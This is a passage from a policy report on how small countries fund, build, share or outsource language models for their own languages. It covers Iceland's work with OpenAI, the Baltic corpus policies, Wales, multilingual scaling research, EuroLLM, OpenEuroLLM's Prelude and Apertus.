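Small countries often spend more on computing than on their language. UT HPC's *Government boosts AI training capacity with a €3.2m procurement* (2025) describes Estonia's purchase as open to anyone who needs fast or confidential computing, including developers of medicines. Estonia also plans to buy up to €20 million of AI computing through a joint European purchase, according to ERR News' *Estonia eyes €20 million share of EU's €10 billion AI computing drive*. That is about twenty times its reported annual spending on language resources. Only a small part is likely to go to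 Estonian language models, which could not use the full amount.

South Korea plans to spend far more. Its science ministry asked for the 4.7 trillion won in its 2027 budget request, but had not settled the details when The Korea Herald published *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* in September 2026. The sum is about ten times the highest estimate of the cost of renting the computing power for any one of the Claude models that Anthropic trained with under 10²⁶ operations. Spread over five years, it would be more than $13 a year per South Korean. If Estonia spent the same total per person, it would spend about $90 million, enough for many adaptations but not for a frontier model.

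### After the grant ends

A language model needs upkeep because laws and prices change, users find mistakes, and better base models come out. For a compact model, the computing for this is cheap. Repeating all of EstLLM's experiments once a year and renting one processor to serve users would together cost less than a tenth of Estonia's reported annual spending on language resources. Keeping three or four engineers on staff would cost more than the computing.

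The usual funding is poorly suited to building and updating a national model, because research grants are meant to produce papers. In a talk on what a national model requires, *Large Language Models (in Sweden, the Nordics and Europe)*, Sahlgren asked for large projects and large awards of computing time, and added "Not research!" because the goal is the model itself. EuroHPC's reviewers score proposals partly on innovation, so a plan to retrain last year's model on this year's text would probably score poorly, even if the updated model might be useful to a ministry.

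Documented effects of short or thin funding include the limits that the GPT-SW3 team reported and the Slovak corpus department's loss of staff over low pay. Using a free model still costs money. AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 validation project* lists the difficulty of hiring skilled people, unprepared data and a lack of suitable hardware among the reasons organisations struggle to use language models. None of the awards or grants in this section was mainly for solving those problems.

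It is harder to show that short grants cause teams to abandon models. GPT-SW3 fits the pattern, since its successor had a named funder for collecting text but not for training. But competition from large companies' open models is also a good explanation. Those models improved so quickly between 2023 and 2024 that AI Sweden itself began adapting Meta's Llama 3. The team might still have dropped GPT-SW3, perhaps rightly, even with ten more years of guaranteed funding.

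Sweden's team stayed together after its project ended by winning European grants. But people who could have maintained a Swedish model instead spent their time on tokenisers and post-training for models in dozens of languages. Smaller teams may well lose people between grants, though no one seems to have recorded how many engineers leave national model projects or why.

Norway comes closest to testing the effect of steady funding. Its National Library is a permanent institution that pays for newspaper text every year, and it released two rounds of models in 2026. But it spends more on that text alone in one year than the Wallenberg Foundation's initial grant in Sweden provided for two, so the amount of money may explain the library's pace as much as the regularity of the funding does.

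## Can a country get foreign companies to improve its language instead?

The big American companies already have the engineers and chips that national projects struggle to pay for, and many people in small countries already use their products. A country can therefore spend its money on text and tests in its own language, give them to those companies and hope that the next model is better. Iceland has made the best-documented attempt. In OpenAI's case study *Government of Iceland*, Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir, then the head of Almannarómur, argued that it was "not enough to gather data and build software locally" and that Icelanders also needed their language in the programs they used every day.

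### What Iceland paid for

Iceland's government ran a language technology programme from 2018 to 2022. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs put in ISK 1,713 million directly, and a research fund added about ISK 542 million, according to the ministry's *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024). At 150 krónur to the euro, the total is about €15 million, or €7.50 a year for each of Iceland's roughly 400,000 residents. Estonia reportedly spends about a tenth as much per speaker on language resources, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

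Universities and companies used the money to build collections of text and recorded speech, spelling and grammar checkers, speech recognition, synthetic voices and machine translation. They published the results under licences that let anyone use them for free, even in commercial products.

Books were harder to include because authors feared losing sales and being imitated. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, describes a compromise with the Writers' Union. The programme cuts each manuscript into pieces of about 500 words, shuffles them and normally leaves out the author's name. A model can learn grammar and vocabulary from the pieces but cannot reproduce the book. It also cannot learn from them how a story develops over a chapter. Still, Iceland got some books into its open collections, while Norway's newspaper contract excludes books.

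The programme was less successful at getting people to use what it produced. Only one employee of Almannarómur, which managed the programme, worked on it, and a planned fund to help businesses adopt the tools still had not been set up by March 2024. To reach the general public, the government went to the companies whose software Icelanders already had.

### How volunteers corrected GPT-4

In May 2022, Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to several American technology companies. A meeting with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, started a collaboration between OpenAI and Miðeind, the company that runs the Icelandic leaderboard.

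Miðeind fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on 300,000 Icelandic examples of what the team wanted, but the results were disappointing. Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, Miðeind's chief executive, said that the ability to write correct Icelandic "just wasn't there".

GPT-4 was much better to begin with, but it still made grammatical mistakes, wrote sentences that read like translations and got facts about Icelandic culture wrong. Þorsteinsson assembled 40 volunteers to correct it. A volunteer gave GPT-4 a request, picked the best of its four answers and edited that answer until it was right.

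Each round of this work gives a developer both of the usual kinds of post-training data. The edited answer is an example to copy, and the volunteer's choice marks one answer as better than three others. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses many such choices to train a second model that scores answers, much as the AI Barometer turns votes into scores. The main model then writes new answers, the second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so a limited number of human choices can affect many answers that no human has read. OpenAI describes how the volunteers worked but not exactly how it used their choices and corrections in training.

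Much still needed fixing after one round. When asked whether Icelandic babies nap outdoors in prams, GPT-4 gave a sensible answer but wrote "fersk hrein vindur" for "fresh clean wind". "Vindur" is masculine, so the adjectives should have been "ferskur hreinn".

According to OpenAI, this kind of feedback produces results with just 100 examples, whereas 300,000 examples failed with GPT-3. The difference doesn't measure the method's efficiency, because the model had changed too. GPT-4 already knew a good deal of Icelandic, and the volunteers were correcting it, while the GPT-3 team was trying to teach a model most of the language. A fair comparison would have used both methods on GPT-4.

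The collaboration then moved on to ordinary text. By September 2024, Iceland had made over 4 billion words available to OpenAI, which had used Icelandic data in GPT-4 Turbo and every later model, according to the ministry. If Icelandic words break into about as many tokens as Estonian ones do in Llama, 4 billion words is about 9 billion tokens, roughly the amount of open Icelandic text that Einarsson used for his encoders.

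Miðeind's experiments also showed that OpenAI's tokeniser handled rare letters badly and cut Icelandic into too many pieces. The ministry says the discussions that followed helped improve support for many languages, especially in GPT-4o, which had a larger and more multilingual vocabulary. Icelanders could not have made that change themselves, because outsiders cannot replace a closed model's tokeniser.

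### Iceland's lessons and its next budget

In its September 2024 account, the ministry advises other language communities to clean their own web text, because foreign developers' filters are built without knowledge of the language, and to publish it under licences that allow commercial use. It also recommends writing tests hard enough to expose a model's weaknesses, so that developers can see what to improve. Miðeind's tests gave OpenAI's developers this kind of guidance. But the ministry writes that it "remains to be seen" whether the leading models can support all languages adequately.

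For 2024 to 2026, a steering group appointed by the culture minister proposed these annual sums:

| Purpose | Million krónur a year | Million euros a year |
|---|---|---|
| Core projects, such as text collections and speech recognition | At least 100 | 0.67 |
| Grants for putting the tools to use | 60 | 0.40 |
| Maintenance | 40 | 0.27 |
| Management, advice and promotion, including to foreign companies | At least 85 | 0.57 |

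The proposed total is at least ISK 285 million a year. The ministry's direct spending in the previous programme averaged about ISK 343 million a year, so the proposal could mean a cut of about a sixth before inflation. But it puts more weight on use. Businesses would have to match the grants with their own money, and the steering group wanted the first grants to favour health and education.

The people consulted on the plan disagreed about whether Iceland should keep building its own tools from scratch or adapt foreign technology, which might be cheaper and work better. The ministry records the disagreement but doesn't settle it. The steering group's list of core projects leans towards adaptation. It includes large language models adapted for Icelandic but no general model trained from scratch. Miðeind's experience supports that choice. GPT-4's release improved the model's Icelandic more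 than 300,000 examples had improved GPT-3's, and Miðeind's translation system also works by prompting large models.

Iceland has since secured a larger sum for AI in general. In October 2025, EuroHPC awarded a group led by Almannarómur about ISK 700 million for a national AI centre, according to Reykjavik University's *ISK 1.4 Billion Allocated for Iceland to Establish National AI and Supercomputing* (2025). The money comes through the EU's Horizon Europe programme and covers half of the centre's ISK 1.4 billion (€9.3 million) budget. The Icelandic partners are contributing the other half as staff time, facilities and project money, so the centre will have less cash than the total suggests.

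The centre will give companies and public bodies free access to computing and advice through LUMI's AI Factory in Finland. Icelandic is one of its main focuses, but it will also support work on health, energy and climate. The University of Iceland says the support is for projects still in development, so it is unlikely to pay the long-term cost of running a public chatbot.

### Estonia opens its corpus

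Estonia took a similar approach in early 2025, when its Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs decided to offer the Estonian National Corpus as open data. Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik report that officials had concluded Estonia could not build a competitor to the global models and should instead make sure those models learned Estonian. The minister, Liisa Pakosta, argued that sharing the text was the only way to get the models to understand the country's culture. Meta was among the first companies to say it intended to use the corpus.

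A year later, Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik could still report only Meta's intention, not a finished model. The government was also preparing to change the law so that developers could train on all public text whose owners had not opted out.

The clearest benefit so far has come from Estonia's own researchers, who used the corpus to make EstLLM much better at Estonian than the Llama model it came from. Meta could presumably get a similar gain, but only if it gave Estonian extra weight in training. The cleaned corpus is only about 0.06% as large as the text on which Meta trained Llama 3, whereas Estonian made up about a quarter of the Estonian team's main training mixture. A company that just added the corpus to its other training text might see little improvement, especially as some of the corpus overlaps with web pages the company already has.

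Supporters of the policy can cite Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik, who write that 63% of Estonian users get incorrect or distorted answers from the most popular models. The two writers attribute this figure to "research" but do not name the study, the models or the number of people asked. The figure also counts users rather than answers, so it might include someone who asked a thousand questions and got one bad answer. Without knowing where the figure came from, readers can't use it to judge how good the models' Estonian was before the corpus opened, or whether it has improved since.

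### Lithuania and Latvia keep more control

Lithuania shares its text more selectively, mainly with projects that serve the state. The Lithuanian Language Institute works with universities and public bodies on collections for particular systems, and the economy ministry's €12 million funding call has a similar aim. The Lithuanian company Neurotechnology makes speech recognition and synthetic voices that handle the language's shifting stress. Blind people and some government services use them.

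These tools help only where people use them. In July 2025, Lithuania's National Audit Office found that just 15% of public institutions used AI, although it thought fully automating administrative work could cut civil servants' workloads by up to 30%.

Latvia has built a public service, Hugo.lv, that anyone can use to translate documents and websites or to turn speech into text and text into speech. The data stays on the state's own systems, so a civil servant can translate a confidential letter without sending it to an American company, which Estonia's open corpus does not make possible.

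A country could easily combine access and control, which Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik present as alternatives in their account of the Baltic policies. Latvia, for example, could publish its text for foreign companies and still run Hugo.lv. Lithuania's policy conflicts more directly with Estonia's. If Lithuania holds back a corpus, companies can still collect Lithuanian from the web for their commercial models, but they miss the edited text that is not online, so their models will probably be worse at Lithuanian.

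### Wales tries several partners

Wales has its own government but is not an independent state. About 850,000 people there speak Welsh, more than twice Iceland's population. In June 2024, the minister responsible put spending on Welsh language technology since 2018 at £2.5 million, according to Government Transformation's *New Welsh government language partnership with OpenAI*. Iceland spent roughly five times as much in five years.

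That month, the Welsh Government announced a partnership with OpenAI in *ChatGPT learns Welsh* (2024). The government would share text and other resources to improve how AI handled Welsh. Anyone, including OpenAI, could already use these resources for free, so the agreement mostly drew attention to them. In return, OpenAI transcribed Welsh handwriting in a joint project with the National Library of Wales, according to the government's review of 2024–25, *Welsh language technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). The transcription is useful to historians and may produce more training text, but it gives little indication of how well ChatGPT handles Welsh. The government's review of 2025–26, published under the same title, does not mention OpenAI.

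Microsoft's work for Wales has had more visible results. It worked with the Welsh government on simultaneous interpretation in Teams, its program for online meetings, and Teams can now transcribe Welsh and English in the same meeting. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, also accepts requests in Welsh. Wales probably had an advantage because its public bodies hold bilingual meetings all the time and could show Microsoft exactly what they needed.

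Welsh researchers have also worked on models themselves. Bangor University adapted Llama 3 to Welsh and has published hundreds of thousands of matching English and Welsh sentences. It is also a partner in UK-LLM, a project led by University College London with the chipmaker Nvidia to build a model that can reason in both languages. According to *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services*, there was too little Welsh text, so the team used existing models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, to create more. The new model's Welsh therefore depends partly on how good the older models' Welsh was.

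On 11 September 2026, the Welsh Government made another agreement, this time with the London company Cosine. The government will supply data, resources and expertise to improve the Welsh of Cosine's model, Lumen, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI* (2026). Peters pointed out in *Wales is trying to teach AI to speak Welsh. Again* (2026) that the similar deal with OpenAI was only two years old.

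Cosine is a less obvious partner for a language policy. The company, founded in 2022, specialises in models that write computer code. According to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026), Cosine is planning a version called Lumen Sovereign for organisations that want to run a model entirely on their own machines, and its main uses include cybersecurity and checks on suspicious bank customers. Neither use requires much Welsh. A council or hospital that handles confidential Welsh documents might benefit, but most Welsh speakers would probably never use the model.

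Cosine's known computing award does not support its description of Lumen Sovereign as a frontier model. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the UK government gave the company 500,000 GPU-hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. If those processors worked as fast as the H100s that trained Olmo 3, the award would cover about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is somewhat more than Tilde's training run used, and about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. Cosine may get more computing power or start from someone else's open model, but Wales should not expect Lumen to match the best commercial systems.

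### Did the partnerships make the difference?

Commercial models write far better Icelandic than they did in 2022, but they also improved at almost everything else in those years. Iceland's ministry cites Miðeind's tests, in which GPT improved gradually with each update. Isolating the effect of the Icelandic text would require training the same model with and without it, as Norway's Mímir project did with books and newspapers. Only OpenAI could do that for GPT, and the ministry gives no such comparison.

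GPT-4 was already much better at Icelandic than GPT-3.5 when the volunteers began correcting it, so the partnership clearly did not cause all of the progress.

Google's record also suggests that a country does not need a close partnership with every company. In March 2024, the ministry still hoped for a collaboration with Google as successful as the one with OpenAI. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 ranked first on Miðeind's leaderboard. Google may have made its own arrangements in between, or used the free Icelandic text without telling anyone. If it did use the text, some of the credit belongs to Iceland's open licences rather than to the visit to OpenAI.

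GPT-4o handles Latvian and Lithuanian fairly well without any such campaign. In a small test by Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues, it got only about 3% of its words wrong in these languages. The test did not include Icelandic, so it doesn't show how much more a partnership would have improved GPT-4o's Latvian and Lithuanian.

The Baltic states could provide a better test, because they chose different policies at about the same time. Before Estonia opened its corpus, the smaller Llama 3.1 model did slightly worse on reading questions in Estonian than in Latvian or Lithuanian. If a later Meta model improved much more in Estonian than in the other two, the corpus would be a likely reason, whereas similar gains in all three languages would be better explained by general progress.

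The most reasonable guess for now is that Iceland's text and tests helped, but that general progress did more. The Estonian experiments show that a few billion words of good text can greatly improve a model if developers give that text enough weight in training. OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave to Icelandic. The improved tokeniser is a more specific achievement, but OpenAI also had reason to improve it for the hundreds of millions of people who speak Hindi, Japanese and other large languages that the old one handled badly.

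### What a country gets back

The Icelandic ministry's two accounts mention no payment from OpenAI or promise to keep supporting Icelandic. In return, Iceland got a better product, which its people can use on the same terms as everyone else. Miðeind also planned to use GPT-4 in its voice assistant, Embla, and Icelandic companies could now have a chatbot in their own language.

OpenAI probably would not have paid much for Icelandic text. Iceland's roughly 9 billion tokens are less than 0.1% of the 13 trillion that Garabík gives for GPT-4. A company could leave them out and lose a few hundred thousand potential customers, most of whom also speak English. A small country that asks for money or guarantees may just be ignored. Critics could still reasonably say that Iceland gave away something valuable, since Norwegian newspapers get about €4 million a year for their text, though that money comes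 from the Norwegian state.

The same weakness makes it hard to keep a company interested. The ministry admits that there is "no way to ensure" that companies will adopt Icelandic technology, though it has found most of them willing if the work is cheap and easy. Its experience with speech technology supports this. Microsoft released Icelandic voices and speech recognition in 2022, and one of its team leaders confirmed that the recogniser used the programme's open data. Google released an Icelandic voice three times. Pressure from Reykjavik University and the association of the visually impaired, and an Icelander who worked at Google, probably helped. Google has not revealed whether it uses the programme's data. Support that depends on one sympathetic employee could end when that person changes jobs.

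Iceland can at least remove reasons for foreign companies not to offer Icelandic. Some have held back because they could not check whether their systems' answers in Icelandic were safe, according to the University of Iceland. Einarsson is leading a project to adapt three well-known safety tests to Icelandic, run them on all the major models and publish the results. Microsoft is paying about ISK 6 million (€40,000) for this, a very small sum compared with the cost of training a model. Public results also let Icelanders see when a new model has got worse at their language, so that they can complain or switch.

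A government has more influence as a customer. It could refuse to buy office software or a chatbot unless the product does well on tests in the country's own language, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. Iceland's plan calls for ministries to lead in using language technology but does not set such a requirement. Iceland's contracts alone might be too small to change a big company's plans, but the requirement would at least affect which company got the work.

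If every foreign company lost interest, Iceland would still have its text, recordings and tests, and anyone could use them to adapt an open model. But it would not have the volunteers' corrections if only OpenAI has them. A country that asks its citizens for corrections should keep a copy and publish it, so that the next company, or its own university, does not have to start again.

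## Can several countries share one model?

Countries already share models in the sense that anyone can download EuroLLM or Apertus. Building one together is harder because the partners have to agree on how much of each language goes into the training text, and that choice largely determines how much a small language gains.

### What languages learn from one another

A model trained on several languages can apply what it learns in one to another, which researchers call transfer. If it has learned from Polish text how fractions work, it needs less Latvian text to learn the same thing. But each language also has its own endings, spellings and idioms, which the model must store in the same parameters. A model with too few parameters gets worse at its existing languages as developers add new ones, a problem usually called the curse of multilinguality.

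Longpre and colleagues measured both effects and fitted a formula for a model's loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts text in a given language:

loss = L + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text in each language. The other letters are fitted constants. As K rises, the term with N grows, so more languages need a larger model. The term with D shrinks slightly, so each language needs less text of its own.

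Suppose a developer wants to expand a model from eight languages to 32 without making it worse at any of the original eight. Under the formula, the developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. The computation rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8. Four separate models for eight languages each would take four times the original computation, so combining them saves only about 4%. Every country then has to run a model 40% larger than its own group of languages would need.

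Sharing a model therefore saves much more text than computing power, but the smallest languages still don't have enough text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 160 billion tokens. If the formula held from one language to 34, an equally good shared model would need about 61 billion tokens per language and over twice as many parameters. Tilde found only 15.4 billion tokens of Estonian. The formula also assumes equal amounts of text in every language and no repetition, which is unrealistic for Estonian.

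Some languages help each other more than others. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on an equal mix of two languages with models trained on a single language. A score of zero meant the second language made no difference to how much text the first one needed. Swedish and Norwegian helped each other, as did Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, and English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for other pairs, so a randomly chosen partner is more likely to hurt than help. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.

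### When languages compete

The worst figures on competition between languages come from very small models. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 252 languages, none with more than 45 million parameters. Adding other languages helped languages with little text as much as having up to 33% more text of their own, but it could hurt languages with plenty of text as much as losing over 85% of their text.

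"Plenty" here meant a billion tokens, so Icelandic would count as a large language. The Chinchilla rule recommends training a 45-million-parameter model on only about 900 million tokens, so a billion tokens of one language would already use up its capacity. An 8-billion-parameter model has nearly 200 times that capacity.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found much less harm in models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. They kept English at 40 billion tokens out of 100 billion and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. With the other languages in their natural proportions, the loss in English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. This doesn't show how well the models learned a small language that shared the remaining 60 billion tokens with hundreds of others.

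Another of their experiments, more useful to small countries, varied the share of English in the training data. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, the loss in other languages began to worsen once English passed about 40%, although scores on ordinary tests did not fall. When the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English until it made up as much as 60% of the total, performance in the other languages barely declined. English seems to do harm mainly when it replaces text in other languages.

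### EuroLLM's mixture

EuroLLM is the obvious case to check, because its developers set out to serve all 24 official EU languages. They added 11 others, including Norwegian and Ukrainian. Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *EuroLLM-9B*, describe three phases of training:

| Phase | Tokens | English | Code and mathematics | All other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 trillion | 50% | 5% | 45% |
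| 2 | 400 billion | 32.5% | 7% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 40 billion | 32.5% | 23% | 44.5% |

English makes up about 48% overall. In the first phase, the team divided the other languages' share according to how much text it had found for each, which favored the larger languages. Bergmanis and colleagues put German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese at 27%, and global languages such as Chinese and Hindi at 14%. With English at 50% and the other European languages at 9%, these figures add up to 100% without code and mathematics, so the 9% is probably a little too high.

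EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the 9% in 22 smaller languages comes to 360 billion. Tilde collected about 490 billion tokens in 19 of those languages and trained on about 570 billion after repeating text in the scarcer ones. Tilde's model therefore got over 50% more text in the smaller languages, in a training run half as long. The two teams filtered and counted their text differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that EuroLLM's developers could have found more.

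The second phase gave the smaller languages a larger share of the training text, and the model's test scores in 11 EU languages rose noticeably. The team switched to better text at the same time, so the new proportions may not have caused the improvement.

English also dominated post-training. It made up 60% of the instruction data for the larger version of the model, and all other languages together made up 20%, according to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026). The training data for Teuken, another shared European model, was also mostly in a few large languages. English accounted for 41.7%, and German, French and Spanish brought the total to about two-thirds (*Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct*, 2024).

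### OpenEuroLLM

The largest attempt at a shared model is OpenEuroLLM, which began in early 2025 with 20 partners and a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the American chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. In December 2025 the project won over 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC supercomputers, in addition to its earlier award on LUMI. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that it was the first AI project to get "strategic access" to several of the machines at once.

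Three months later, Hajič said the project still faced significant challenges in "securing more compute for creating the final models". OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) also set out a plan to release an 8-billion-parameter model "by next summer". Five days after that, AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) gave autumn as the date for the first models.

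The first official model, Prelude, came out on 3 December 2026, a few months late if "next summer" meant 2026. It has 9 billion parameters, and the consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages, using 1,024 processors of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* warns against using it as a chatbot, because it has had no instruction or safety training. A conversational version is due within weeks, and OpenEuroLLM has started on a model with 32 billion parameters.

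Training Prelude took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, which would cost $1.1–1.9 million at the rental prices used for the other models. That is $31,000–53,000 for each of its 35 languages, several times the cost of EstLLM's final run. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on as much text would need about 4.3 million hours on Leonardo's chips, if they ran at 40% of their peak speed. The two runs together would use over half of the December award before any experiments or failed runs, so Hajič's request for more is understandable.

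Only 20% of Prelude's training text is in languages other than English. This looks like a step backwards from EuroLLM, but the amounts are similar:

| Model | Training text (trillions of tokens) | Share in languages other than English | Tokens in those languages (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde's model | 2 | 66% | 1.3 |
| EuroLLM, 9 billion parameters | 4 | 47% | 1.9 |
| Prelude | 10 | 20% | 2 |
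| Apertus | 15 | 40% | 6 |

Prelude's developers kept about as much non-English text as EuroLLM's did and added several trillion tokens of English, code and mathematics. Based on Foroutan and colleagues' results, the addition should do little harm to the model's other languages, though they only tested training data that was up to 60% English.

The early results are decent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Prelude 9B*, reports from the consortium's own charts that Prelude beat EuroLLM, Apertus and Llama models of similar size on German tests but was clearly behind Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The consortium had not specifically checked whether the German test questions appeared in the training data. It also published detailed results for Norwegian and Finnish. It acknowledges that the model is strongest in languages with a lot of text, so a Latvian or Maltese ministry would have to run its own tests to see how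 well the model handles its language.

### Translating the web for everyone

Some of Prelude's text in smaller languages is machine-translated, and these translations may be the project's most useful shared product. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web pages into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. The result contains 182 times as much Maltese as a leading collection of ordinary web text, and 153 times as much Irish.

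The larger translation models alone used about 3.1 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. At $1.50 an hour, that is about $4.7 million, more than Prelude's final training run would cost. A single small country would probably not pay that much for translated web pages, but once the software existed, adding each further language was cheap.

To test the result, the researchers trained small models on 100 billion tokens of either translated or ordinary web text. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations matched the others' final score after 28 billion tokens and finished about 15% higher. The English pages were probably better to begin with, so this doesn't show translated text is better than original text of the same quality. In Norwegian, models trained on original text were better at idioms and local knowledge.

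The smallest languages may not gain as much. Larger models translated the pages into only 16 of the languages, and the other 20 have only translations by much smaller programs that work one sentence at a time. The team had people rate translation quality in seven languages, the smallest of them Finnish, with one native speaker reading ten documents in each. Poor machine translation in web collections seems to have hurt Estonian models' grammar, so someone should check the Maltese translations before a developer trains on 182 times as much Maltese.

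### TrustLLM, a smaller group of related languages

Iceland joined a narrower project, TrustLLM, which aims to build a model for the Germanic languages, especially those with fewer speakers. The project has 11 partners and €7 million from the EU's Horizon programme. Miðeind and the University of Iceland share about a fifth of the money, or €1.4 million, although Icelandic has well under 1% of Germanic-language speakers.

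Iceland has more influence in TrustLLM than in OpenEuroLLM, although TrustLLM has less than a fifth of the budget. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists no university or company from Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania or Malta. The three-year TrustLLM project was still running in November 2025, when AI Sweden described the project's goal as an open system for building "modular and scalable" European models. Neither partner's account mentions a finished model, so it is hard to judge what Iceland's influence has achieved.

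The case for grouping related languages is also weaker than it sounds. Chang and colleagues found that small languages gained most from others with similar grammar. But when Foroutan and colleagues trained models on a group of mostly Slavic languages, English helped the smaller ones as much as Russian did until the large language, whether English or Russian, made up more than half of the text. Beyond that point Russian was slightly better, and a combination of the two worked best. A Germanic model gets some of the benefit of both English and a related large language, because English is Germanic.

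### Apertus, built by one country for anyone to adapt

Switzerland built its own model without negotiating with other countries. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and updated it in June and July 2026. The licence lets anyone adapt the model and sell the result, so other countries can build on the larger version without paying for its training, which would cost $13–21 million if the computing power were rented.

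Apertus covers over 1,800 languages, and about 40% of its original training text was not in English. Most of these languages have far less text than an even split of that 40% would require, which is over 3 billion tokens each. When Chang and colleagues gathered all the text they could find in 1,572 languages, only 252 had at least 1.5 million tokens, or about 15 novels. Many of the rest had little beyond a Bible translation.

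Training on a broad mixture of languages seems to help a small language that has a reasonable amount of text. Before further training for EstLLM, the smaller Apertus model was well ahead of Llama in Estonian, although Llama overtook it afterwards. A language with far less text, such as Latgalian, would probably benefit much less from being included in the mixture.

### Who chooses the mixture?

Hajič presented OpenEuroLLM's training data mixture as something to be "experimentally determined", and the consortium trained a series of 2-billion-parameter models on 4 trillion tokens each to find the best proportions. Such experiments can identify the best mixture only after someone has decided what counts as best.

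A change to a shared model could raise its score by one point in German and lower it by ten in Latvian. The average speaker would be better off, because German has about 90 million speakers and Latvian 2.2 million, but the change is clearly bad if each language counts equally. A consortium's members could vote on how to weight the languages, or leave the choice to the engineers who write the test script, who may not realise they are making a political decision. OpenEuroLLM's *Initial Training Data Catalogue* describes the composition of the training text as a separate task within the project. AI Sweden coordinates the tokeniser, which affects how much each language costs to use.

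A small country could ask for a guarantee that the developers use all its good text at least once. This would affect the large languages very little. Including all 490 billion tokens that Tilde found in the smaller languages would have raised their share of EuroLLM's mixture from 9% to about 12%. Foroutan and colleagues found that such additions don't make a model worse at English as long as it still trains on enough English text.

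### Who runs it and keeps it up to date?

Hosting is easier to agree on because each country can run its own copy of an open model. Prelude, at about 18 gigabytes, fits on one good graphics card. André Martins, one of EuroLLM's leaders, recommends in his presentation *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe* (2025) using supercomputers only for training and paying cloud companies to run the finished models. A government that hired an American cloud company for this would again face the legal exposure it may have wanted to avoid.

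Maintenance is a bigger problem. EuroLLM received 1.68 million GPU-hours through an Extreme Scale award, but Martins complained that a six-month wait for computing "kills EU's competitiveness" and wanted successful projects to have their awards renewed automatically. The team also changes. Several of EuroLLM's developers worked at the Portuguese company Unbabel when they built the 9-billion-parameter version. The 2026 report on the larger model no longer listed Unbabel among the developers' employers, but it did list the American translation company TransPerfect.

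A permanent public body might do better. In July 2026, the European Commission's translation department released an open model for all 24 official EU languages, Slator reports. The department built it by training Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, further on text from the EU institutions. It employs translators for all 24 languages, who could check and correct the model's answers for as long as the EU needs translations. But its duties cover only the official languages, so Icelandic, Norwegian and Latgalian would still depend on someone else.

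## What can countries without Europe's shared supercomputers do?

A university in Ljubljana or a company in Riga can apply to EuroHPC for free computing time, but a team in Kazakhstan or Mongolia has to borrow processors, rent them or find someone to pay for them. The table compares four Asian projects.

| Project | People | Text in the language | Processors | Known money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
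| KazLLM, Kazakhstan | 22 million speakers | Part of a 150-billion-token mixture | 64 H100s, lent | Unclear | 12.7 points above Llama in Kazakh |
| SozKZ, Kazakhstan | 22 million speakers | 9 billion tokens | 8 H100s, rented | About $70 for the largest model's final run | Close to guessing on most tests |
| Egune, Mongolia | 3.5 million residents | 10 million sentences | Unclear | $3.5 million from one bank | No known scores |
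| Typhoon-S, Thailand | Over 60 million speakers | 64 billion tokens | 8 H100s | Under $800 for post-training | 4.5 points above Qwen in Thai |

Kazakh has about 17 times as many speakers as Estonian but not much more text, if any. In *SozKZ*, Tukenov (2026) combined 18 collections of Kazakh text, mostly from the web, and had 9 billion tokens left after cleaning. Tilde found 15.4 billion tokens of Estonian. The counts are hard to compare because Tukenov's tokeniser, built only for Kazakh, uses a half to a third as many tokens per word as the tokenisers of multilingual models.

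### KazLLM and its lent servers

In 2024, Kazakhstan's government asked the Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI) at Nazarbayev University to build a national language model. According to ISSAI (2026), companies lead such work in most countries, but Kazakh companies spend little on research.

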